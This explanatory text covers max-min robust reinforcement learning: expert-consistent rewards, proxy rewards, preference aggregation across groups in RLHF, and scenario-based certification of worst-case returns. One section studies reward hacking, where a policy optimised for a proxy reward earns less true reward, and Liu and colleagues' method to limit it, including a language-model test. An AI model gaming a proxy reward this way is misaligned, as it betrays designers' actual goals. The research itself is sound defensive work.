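In the two-scenario example, which has a single decision, the constraints are t ≤ 10μ₁, t ≤ 6μ₂ and μ₁ + μ₂ = 1. The solution is μ₁ = 0.375 and t = 3.75, as before. Standard solvers handle such programs in polynomial time, whereas the same problem with two transition tables is NP-hard in general. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the program has 10,001 variables. A robot with continuous states can't be represented by a finite table, so it still needs approximate training.

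Memory helps only if the policy can observe its rewards. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but which is which is unknown in advance. Choosing by coin toss at every step guarantees an expected return of 5 at γ = 0.9, the most that a policy can guarantee without observing its rewards. A policy that observes the first reward can adapt, as in the three-state example, and guarantee 9.5.

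### Rewards consistent with an expert

The candidate rewards can come from an expert's behaviour. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert's return is within ε of the best possible. Every set of weights that satisfies this condition is a scenario.

In their example, an agent can take one of two routes, and there are two basic reward functions.

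| Route | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Bottom | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The expert takes the top route. With ε = 25, both rewards are consistent with this choice, because the expert loses nothing under reward 1 and only 20 under reward 2. Apprenticeship learning, which requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under every basic reward, selects the top route. The max-min policy takes the bottom route and guarantees a return of 90 instead of 70. Mixing the routes doesn't help, since any use of the top route lowers the return under reward 2.

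The example also shows that the max-min rule makes little use of the expert's choice. If mixtures of the two rewards are allowed, the worst consistent mixture gives the top route 90 − ε for any ε up to 20. The rule therefore selects the bottom route for every positive ε, even though the expert's choice suggests that the correct reward is close to reward 1.

The set of consistent weights is infinite, so the linear program has infinitely many constraints. Huang and colleagues generate them as needed. For each proposed solution, the algorithm finds the worst consistent reward and adds a constraint if the policy's value under that reward is below the minimum value given in the solution. Combined with the ellipsoid method, this gives an exact answer in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice. Their faster alternative uses Follow the Perturbed Leader, and its error after T rounds is at most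 proportional to 1/√T.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

A proxy reward is a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) use max-min training to protect against the proxy's flaws. They start from a reference policy that behaves acceptably but could be better, such as one that imitates existing controllers. They use a 2025 definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

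The scenario set contains every reward function whose correlation with the proxy is ρ across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. Liu and colleagues rescale all the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the same weighting, so the reference policy earns 0 in every scenario.

Any reward in the set equals ρ times the proxy plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The adversary controls only the remainder, and does the most damage by making it low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. Let L(s, a) be the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the reference policy's, m the new policy's mean proxy reward, and D the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's visits (the chi-squared divergence). The worst-case return is then

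ρm − √(1 − ρ²) √(D − m²),

and the reward that causes it is

ρ R_proxy − √(1 − ρ²) (L − 1 − m R_proxy) / √(D − m²).

With m² subtracted, changes in behaviour that exactly follow the proxy incur no penalty. If the true reward is in the set, this worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three actions with proxy rewards of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the correlation ρ is 0.4. Always taking the first action gives m = 1.22 and D = 2, so the worst case is 0.49 − 0.65 = −0.16. Taking the first action two thirds of the time and the second one third gives m = 0.82 and D = m², so the penalty disappears and the worst case is 0.33, the highest any policy can achieve. When ρ is above about 0.87, the best policy always takes the first action.

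The formula does not cover states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The correlation does not limit the rewards for these, so the worst reward can be arbitrarily low.

### The training loop

Because the worst reward has a formula, training needs no search for it. The algorithm, Max-Min, first runs the reference policy to measure the proxy's mean and standard deviation, then repeats four steps:

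1. Run the current policy and rescale its proxy rewards.
2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. Its output gives an estimate of L.
3. Estimate m and D.
4. Update the policy with PPO to raise the worst-case return.

A variant called Linear Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. This assumption excludes implausible rewards and shows the designer which features an adversary would exploit.

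Liu and colleagues tested the method on five tasks. In the last one, both rewards come from reward models, networks trained to predict which responses people prefer. The researchers tried nine values of ρ for each task and report choosing the one with the best worst-case return.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (merging onto a highway) | Speed, acceleration, distance between cars | Commute time replaces speed | 0.3 |
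| Pandemic (setting lockdown levels) | Infections, strictness, smooth changes | Adds political cost | 0.7 |
| Glucose (dosing insulin) | Expected cost to the patient | Health risk | 0.9 |
| Tomato (watering plants on a grid) | Watered plants, plus a large bonus in one place | Watered plants | 0.4 |
| Language model | Reward model with 70 million parameters | Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 0.4 |

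### Worst-case and average results

The main baseline, ORPO, maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy's visit frequencies. ORPO\* is the same method with a more thoroughly trained discriminator. The worst-case returns in the first table exclude visits to places the reference policy never reached.

| Task | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
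| Traffic | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 | −11,900 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 | −682,000 |
| Glucose | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 | – |
| Tomato | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 | – |
| Language model | −1.84 | – | −0.10 | – |

Max-Min did best on four of the five tasks, partly because it was trained to maximise the quantity being measured. The very large losses come from D, which grows rapidly when a policy often goes where the reference policy rarely went. On Tomato, ORPO\* did better than Max-Min. Max-Min visited unseen places about a third as often there, but counting such visits would put it ahead only if each one had a reward below about −13,500.

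Every figure in the table is negative, while the reference policy scores 0. Training therefore gave a worse guarantee than leaving the reference policy unchanged, and the lower bound doesn't rule out reward hacking for any of these policies. Linear Max-Min's worst cases were positive when the adversary could only reweight the proxy's features (0.20 on Traffic and 0.65 on Pandemic), but fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the adversary used the true reward's features.

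The second table shows the average true return, in each task's original units.

| Task | Reference | ORPO | ORPO\* | Max-Min | Linear Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −675 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −9.9 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | – |
| Tomato | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | – |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | – |

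Only ORPO on Pandemic did worse than the reference policy. Max-Min did not, but it earned less than ORPO on Traffic, Tomato and the language model. Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations and averaged the returns. On Traffic and Pandemic, Max-Min had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, although Linear Max-Min was ahead at some of them.

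Max-Min's true return depends heavily on the choice of ρ. On Traffic, it was higher than the reference policy's at ρ = 0.3 and 0.4 but worse at the other seven values. On Pandemic, it was worse at six of the nine. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to rely on the worst-case score to avoid the values where Max-Min does worse, or obtain true rewards for a sample of states and estimate the correlation.

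The language-model test has the fewest comparisons. ORPO\* does not apply because the algorithm computes the divergence directly from the models' probabilities, without a discriminator. Linear Max-Min is missing because each reward has only one feature. The only extra baseline is the mean of five small reward models, which reached a true return of 16.12 and had a lower worst case than Max-Min. The test does not include the usual KL penalty, more cautious ways of combining reward models, or InfoRM and RRM, two methods for making the reward model more robust. The policy had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the "true" reward was a model's prediction.

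### Groups with different preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. If people disagree, there may be no single true reward to approximate. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) treats each group's reward function as a scenario.

"MaxMin-RLHF: Alignment with Diverse Human Preferences" shows that a single reward model fits the average of different groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplies. The paper's lower bound on a group's loss grows as the group becomes smaller and its preferences more distinctive. In a test with film reviews, the majority preferred positive text and a minority preferred short text. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive text and ignored length.

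Chakraborty and colleagues' method needs no group labels. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between matching people to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting each model to the people matched to it. The method then trains the policy to maximise the lowest expected reward across the groups. *MPO* (2025) points out that this is the same as maximising a weighted sum of the rewards while an adversary chooses the weights. Chakraborty and colleagues report better results than earlier methods with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B, both small by current standards.

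### When one group dictates the outcome

A group that is hard to please can determine the max-min solution. Suppose three groups rate two responses on a common scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Groups 1 and 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Group 3 is always the worst off, so the max-min policy always gives Q. The other groups lose 0.6 so that group 3 can gain 0.05, even if group 3 is 2 per cent of the population. A group could also control what the policy gives by understating its ratings.

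One reply is to guarantee each group a minimum and then maximise the average. If group 3 must get at least 0.12, the best policy gives P 60 per cent of the time, and the other groups average 0.66. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) applies this idea to deciding which preference comparisons to collect on a limited budget. The best selection first brings every group up to its minimum with as few comparisons as possible, then uses the rest of the budget wherever the remaining loss is largest. Someone still has to set the minimums, and it must be possible to meet them all at once.

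Another reply is to judge each group by its own standards. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) computes each response's advantage relative to the rewards of the same preference group, so a group doesn't gain influence just by giving low scores. In the example, we could minimise the largest ratio of a group's best attainable rating to the rating it gets. The resulting policy gives P two thirds of the time, and every group gets about 78 per cent of its best attainable rating.

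*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) limits each group's influence directly. Under its strictest condition, a group that misreports its preferences can't raise the probability of its favourite response above its share of the population. Group 3 could then obtain Q at most 2 per cent of the time. The condition stops group 3 from dictating the outcome but leaves it with an average of only 0.101, which removes most of the protection that max-min training was meant to provide.

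The conflict disappears if different people can receive different responses. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists personalisation as an alternative to one compromise policy, along with showing several answers or writing a consensus statement. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a guarantee for the personalised case that holds even when groups overlap. Its algorithm, GLHF, uses one comparison per user to learn a policy that depends on the user's groups. With enough data, no group on average prefers any fixed mix of responses to this policy by much.

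They measure the result by distortion, the average utility of a group's best fixed mix divided by what the policy gives that group. Comparisons reveal which response a person prefers but only indirectly by how much, so some distortion is unavoidable in the worst case. If a person prefers one response to another with a probability that is a logistic function of β times the difference in utility, the bound approaches

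(β/2) (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

which is about 1.3 for β = 2 and 2.5 for β = 5. No algorithm can guarantee less for all possible groups, but the distortion approaches 1 if a group's members share a favourite response that the policy is allowed to give.

In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for one mix of responses that no other mix beats in pairwise comparisons. Brodkey and colleagues' method requires knowing the groups in advance and each user's group during use. Reaching the same accuracy for a group with 1 per cent of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as for a group with 10 per cent.

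## How far a measured worst case can be trusted

A policy's reported worst-case return is an estimate, whatever method produced the policy. It comes from a limited number of scenarios, with a limited number of episodes in each, and these two limits cause errors in opposite directions.

### Missed scenarios and unlucky estimates

A test that misses the true worst scenario makes the policy look too good. Noise has the opposite effect, because the lowest of many estimates often comes from a scenario with an unlucky batch of episodes.

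Suppose a policy has a true return of 50 in each of 100 scenarios, and each estimate has a standard error of 4. With normally distributed errors, the lowest of the 100 estimates is on average 2.5 standard errors too low, so the reported worst case will be near 40. If one scenario had a true return of 30, its estimate would be the lowest about 99 times in 100, and the bias would almost disappear. The bias is largest when many scenarios tie for worst. Worst-case training tends to produce such ties, so comparing methods by their lowest estimates can be unfair to the more robust policy.

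To remove this bias, the tester can run fresh episodes in the selected scenario and ignore the ones that led to its selection. In the example, the fresh episodes average about 50. But they provide no information about scenarios that the search never tried.

Noisy return estimates can also make the tester overlook a bad scenario that the search did try. Suppose one of the 100 scenarios has a true return of 45 and the others 50. With a standard error of 4, the bad scenario has the lowest estimate only about 12 per cent of the time. Otherwise the tester reruns the wrong scenario and reports about 50. Running 16 times as many episodes in every scenario reduces the standard error to 1, and the tester then picks the right scenario about 99 per cent of the time. During training, the same mistake means that the gradient step is computed on the wrong scenario.

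### How many scenarios to test

The calculation for groups of random adversaries also applies to tests. If a share p of scenarios is bad, N independent draws miss them all with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 per cent, this probability is 0.37 for 100 draws, and a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one bad scenario takes 299 draws. When p is 0.1 per cent, it takes 2,995. The value of p depends on the distribution the tester draws from.

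A grid is the main alternative. Suppose a policy fails only when every uncertain parameter lies in a particular tenth of its range. A grid with a point in the middle of each tenth is certain to hit this region, but its size grows tenfold with each added parameter. A larger grid also produces more noisy estimates, which increases the bias in the lowest one. The last column assumes that all true returns are 50 and the standard error is 4.

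| Uncertain parameters | Grid points | Random draws for a 95% chance of a hit | Average lowest estimate on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 100 | 299 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 37.0 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 30.5 |

The first three rows match the sizes of the grids on which Tanabe and colleagues tested M2TD3.

Random draws do better than a grid when only one parameter matters. Suppose the policy fails in a band covering 1 per cent of the friction range, whatever the other five parameters are. The grid of a million points includes only ten friction values, so it has about a 10 per cent chance of hitting the band. With 299 random draws, the chance is 95 per cent.

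### The scenario approach

The coverage calculation applies to a finished policy. A policy trained on the same random scenarios will tend to have better returns in them than in new ones. The scenario approach, from robust control, corrects for this. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) showed that when an optimisation problem has many possible constraints, a solution satisfying enough randomly drawn ones violates only a small portion of the rest.

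In policy training, each sampled scenario ω_i gives the constraint J(π, ω_i) ≥ t, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest guaranteed return t. The violation risk is the probability that a new scenario has an expected return below t. Let d be the number of quantities that the optimiser can adjust, including t. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the violation risk exceeds ε with probability at most

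Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N scenarios. For some problems this is the exact probability, so no better bound can hold for all convex problems.

A symmetry argument gives the intuition. A support scenario is one whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem with d decision variables has at most d of them. If one more scenario is added to the original N, it can break the guarantee only if it is a support scenario of the enlarged sample. Since each of the N + 1 scenarios is equally likely to have been drawn last, this happens with probability at most d/(N + 1).

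For a finished policy, only t can still be adjusted, so d = 1 and the bound becomes (1 − ε)^N, the same as in the coverage calculation. Keeping the violation risk below 1 per cent with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ then takes 1,146 scenarios. With ten adjustable quantities it takes 2,942, compared with 8,675 under an earlier bound.

The theorem requires all the scenarios, including the new one, to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The distribution can be unknown, but scenarios picked by an adversary do not qualify. The problem must also be convex, which here means that returns are concave in the policy's parameters, and it needs a unique solution or a fixed rule for breaking ties. Neural-network policies do not meet the convexity condition. For convex problems, *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolbox that computes these guarantees.

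### Without convexity

In a non-convex problem, every scenario may be a support scenario, so no useful limit is available in advance. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018), in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, therefore assess the risk after solving the problem. They look for a small subset of k scenarios from which the same algorithm would have produced the same solution. Except with probability β, the violation risk is then at most

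ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N C(N, k))]^(1/(N−k)).

With 1,000 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 5.4 per cent for k = 6 and 7.7 per cent for k = 11. If the subset has to include every scenario, the bound is 100 per cent.

This result also covers algorithms that stop at a suboptimal solution, so it is relevant to approximate training. The general method for finding the subset removes scenarios one at a time and solves the problem again, which could mean training a network 1,000 times. The loop that trains on the current worst scenario offers a shortcut. Suppose it computes returns exactly, makes no random choices and works from a fixed list of scenarios. If we keep only the scenarios it selected at least once, plus the worst one for the final policy, a second run would make the same selections and end with the same policy and t. A loop that used 11 of 1,000 random scenarios would then produce a policy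 with a violation risk of at most 7.7 per cent. With noisy returns, the second run might select different scenarios, and the argument would no longer hold.

*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) extends the idea with bounds that do not require non-degeneracy. Earlier work commonly assumed this condition, which means that the support scenarios alone lead to the same solution as the full sample.

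### Certifying policies in unknown environments

In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) certified policies with the same 200 random environments they had used for training. Each policy had to complete a task, such as flying a drone to a target without a crash, and t was its lowest probability of success across these environments. They trained each policy by taking gradient steps on the current worst environment, then counted the environments tied for worst and treated these as the support scenarios.

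On nine problems, the certified violation risk was between 15 and 52 per cent, while the risk in new environments was between 0.2 and 9.5 per cent, so the bounds held but were loose. They assume non-degeneracy and an optimal policy, and there is no proof that the gradient method finds one. At the same confidence level, testing on 200 separate environments would have certified a risk of 5.6 per cent for any finished policy.

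Rickard and colleagues also tried a rectangular set, in which the interval for each transition probability ran from the lowest to the highest value in the sample. Its certified risk was 100 per cent on every problem except a toy example, because nearly every sampled environment determined the end of some interval and so counted as a support scenario.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, kept the training and test environments apart. In most of their experiments there were 300 of each, and the transition probabilities were unknown even in the sampled environments. Their method works in four steps:

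1. Train a policy on the training environments by any method.
2. Record episodes in each test environment and compute confidence intervals for its transition probabilities.
3. Use robust value iteration to find a lower limit on the policy's return in each test environment.
4. Report the lowest of these limits, together with a bound on the violation risk.

For a drone with unknown wind conditions, the method certified a success probability of at least 0.710, with a violation risk of at most 2.7 per cent. The policy's true lowest success probability in the sampled environments was 0.711, and its success probability fell below 0.710 in 0.3 per cent of 1,000 new ones. If the returns had been known exactly, the method would have certified a risk of at most 1.5 per cent from 300 test environments. The certified bound is higher because it allows for a few of the lower limits being wrong.

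A designer can also decide in advance to ignore the k worst test environments, which raises both the guaranteed return and the risk. For the drone, ignoring the five worst raised the risk bound to 5.2 per cent and the observed risk to 2.3 per cent. The bound depends on the number of test environments, not on the size of the model or the training method, so in principle it also applies to neural networks.

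These certificates bound how often the return falls below t but not how far, so they do not give the robust value. A policy can have a violation risk of 1 per cent and still fail completely in some scenarios.

### When the true environment lies in a confidence set

The scenario approach suits a factory that makes many slightly different robot arms. The owner of a single arm has one unknown environment and data from it, and the sets that Grand-Clément builds from confidence intervals suit this case. The robust value is a valid lower bound whenever the set contains the true environment, which happens with probability at least 1 − β, without assuming a distribution over environments.

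*Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019) uses the term "safe return estimate" for a lower bound on a policy's return that holds with a chosen probability. If the estimate is too low, the designer may collect more data or keep the existing policy.

If the scenario set contains the true environment, the true return is guaranteed to be at least the exact robust value. An approximate adversary may miss the worst scenario and so overestimate that value, and even then the true return can fall below the estimate. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) raises this objection to earlier methods that could not ensure a valid lower bound.

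All the intervals have to be correct at once, so the usual method divides the permitted error β among them. This widens each interval only moderately. With 1,000 observations of a transition, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives a single 95 per cent interval of ±0.043. For 1,000 such intervals to hold together with 95 per cent confidence, each must be ±0.073.

Ignoring connections between states can widen the uncertainty set much more. Suppose a robot has the same probability of slipping in 20 states, and the designer has 50 observations from each. Separate intervals that all hold together with 95 per cent confidence are ±0.26, but pooling the 1,000 observations reduces this to ±0.04. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) generalises this by using the data to restrict the shared parameters instead of each transition separately. The resulting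 sets are much smaller but harder to optimise over, so the method encloses them in simpler shapes that still contain every plausible environment.

### Moving the set towards the data

Many designers centre Ω on a simulator and enlarge it until it seems likely to include reality. If the simulator is very inaccurate, the enlarged set also includes many irrelevant scenarios. Suppose a simulated robot moves forward with probability 0.9 and slips sideways with probability 0.1, while the real one has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. To include the real robot, the set must let the adversary move 0.3 of the probability to other outcomes. The adversary can then use that 0.3 to make the robot fall over, which the real robot may never do.

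In *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information*, Awad, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) centre the set on an estimate of the real environment instead. They make this estimate by choosing the transition probabilities that best explain a small amount of real data, subject to known limits on how much reality can differ from the simulator. Such a limit might come from the range of a robot's payload. If the estimate in the example is 0.65 and 0.35, an allowance of 0.05 is enough. But if the assumed limits are wrong, the estimate may stay wrong however much data the designer collects.

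### Scenarios outside the set

Tests inside Ω give no evidence about scenarios outside it unless the designer assumes that something stays the same. Saengkyongam and colleagues state such assumptions for one-step decisions. In their model, environments can change the distribution of the variables that describe each case, some of which the policy doesn't observe. The reward must depend on these variables and the action in the same way in every environment. Every environment must also be able to produce every combination of observed variables, so the policy never has to extrapolate.

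A doctor might choose a dose using a patient's weight and a laboratory reading that depends on both an unobserved illness and the hospital's equipment. The same reading can then mean different things in different hospitals, so a policy that relies on it may fail in a new one. A policy based on weight alone is invariant if the average effect of each dose at a given weight is the same in all hospitals. It may do worse than the other policy in familiar hospitals because it ignores the useful information in the reading.

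Data can show whether a relationship is the same across the observed environments, but the method assumes it will also hold in new ones. Data from three hospitals with the same equipment would not reveal the problem with the reading. If the policy observed every relevant variable, the best dose for a given patient would be the same everywhere, so invariance would not matter.

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that new transition probabilities are weighted sums of known components. Its bound on the loss in return weakens as the new weights move away from those seen in training. The bound does not apply if the real transition probabilities cannot be written as a weighted sum of those components.

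### A test procedure

Reusing the training adversary in the final test can repeat its mistakes. If a critic overestimates returns with heavy boxes, the adversary avoids those boxes during training, and would avoid them again in a test. A sounder procedure keeps the two apart:

1. Before training, define Ω and a distribution over it, and set aside random test scenarios. For a violation risk of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, 299 are enough.
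2. Use other scenarios to train the policy, tune its settings and choose the final version, then stop changing it.
3. Run the policy in the reserved scenarios. Compute a lower confidence limit for each return and report the lowest, with a risk bound that allows for errors in these limits.
4. Attack the finished policy with several search methods that played no part in training. If the training adversary followed a critic's gradient, the test could use an evolutionary search based on real episodes. Start each search from many points and report how many episodes it used.
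5. Run fresh episodes in the worst scenarios from each search, and report the lowest result with a confidence interval.
6. Test some scenarios just outside Ω separately, to see how quickly the return falls there.

The random test and the searches can give very different figures without contradicting each other. Suppose the lowest limit in the random test is 60, and a search finds a scenario with a return of 20. Returns below 60 may still be rare, but the robust value is at most 20. If the training adversary found a worst case of 55 for the same policy, it missed at least 35 points of the possible loss.

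Comparing several policies on the same reserved scenarios weakens the guarantee, because the best-scoring policy may have done well by chance. For 20 finished policies, dividing the permitted error equally among them raises the number of scenarios required from 299 to 597.

If the designer uses a failure from the test to improve the policy, the old certificate no longer applies. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses sampled episodes to identify a region of safe states, then continues training the agent from states that appear unsafe. This is a sensible use of test results, but the retrained policy needs to be tested on new scenarios.
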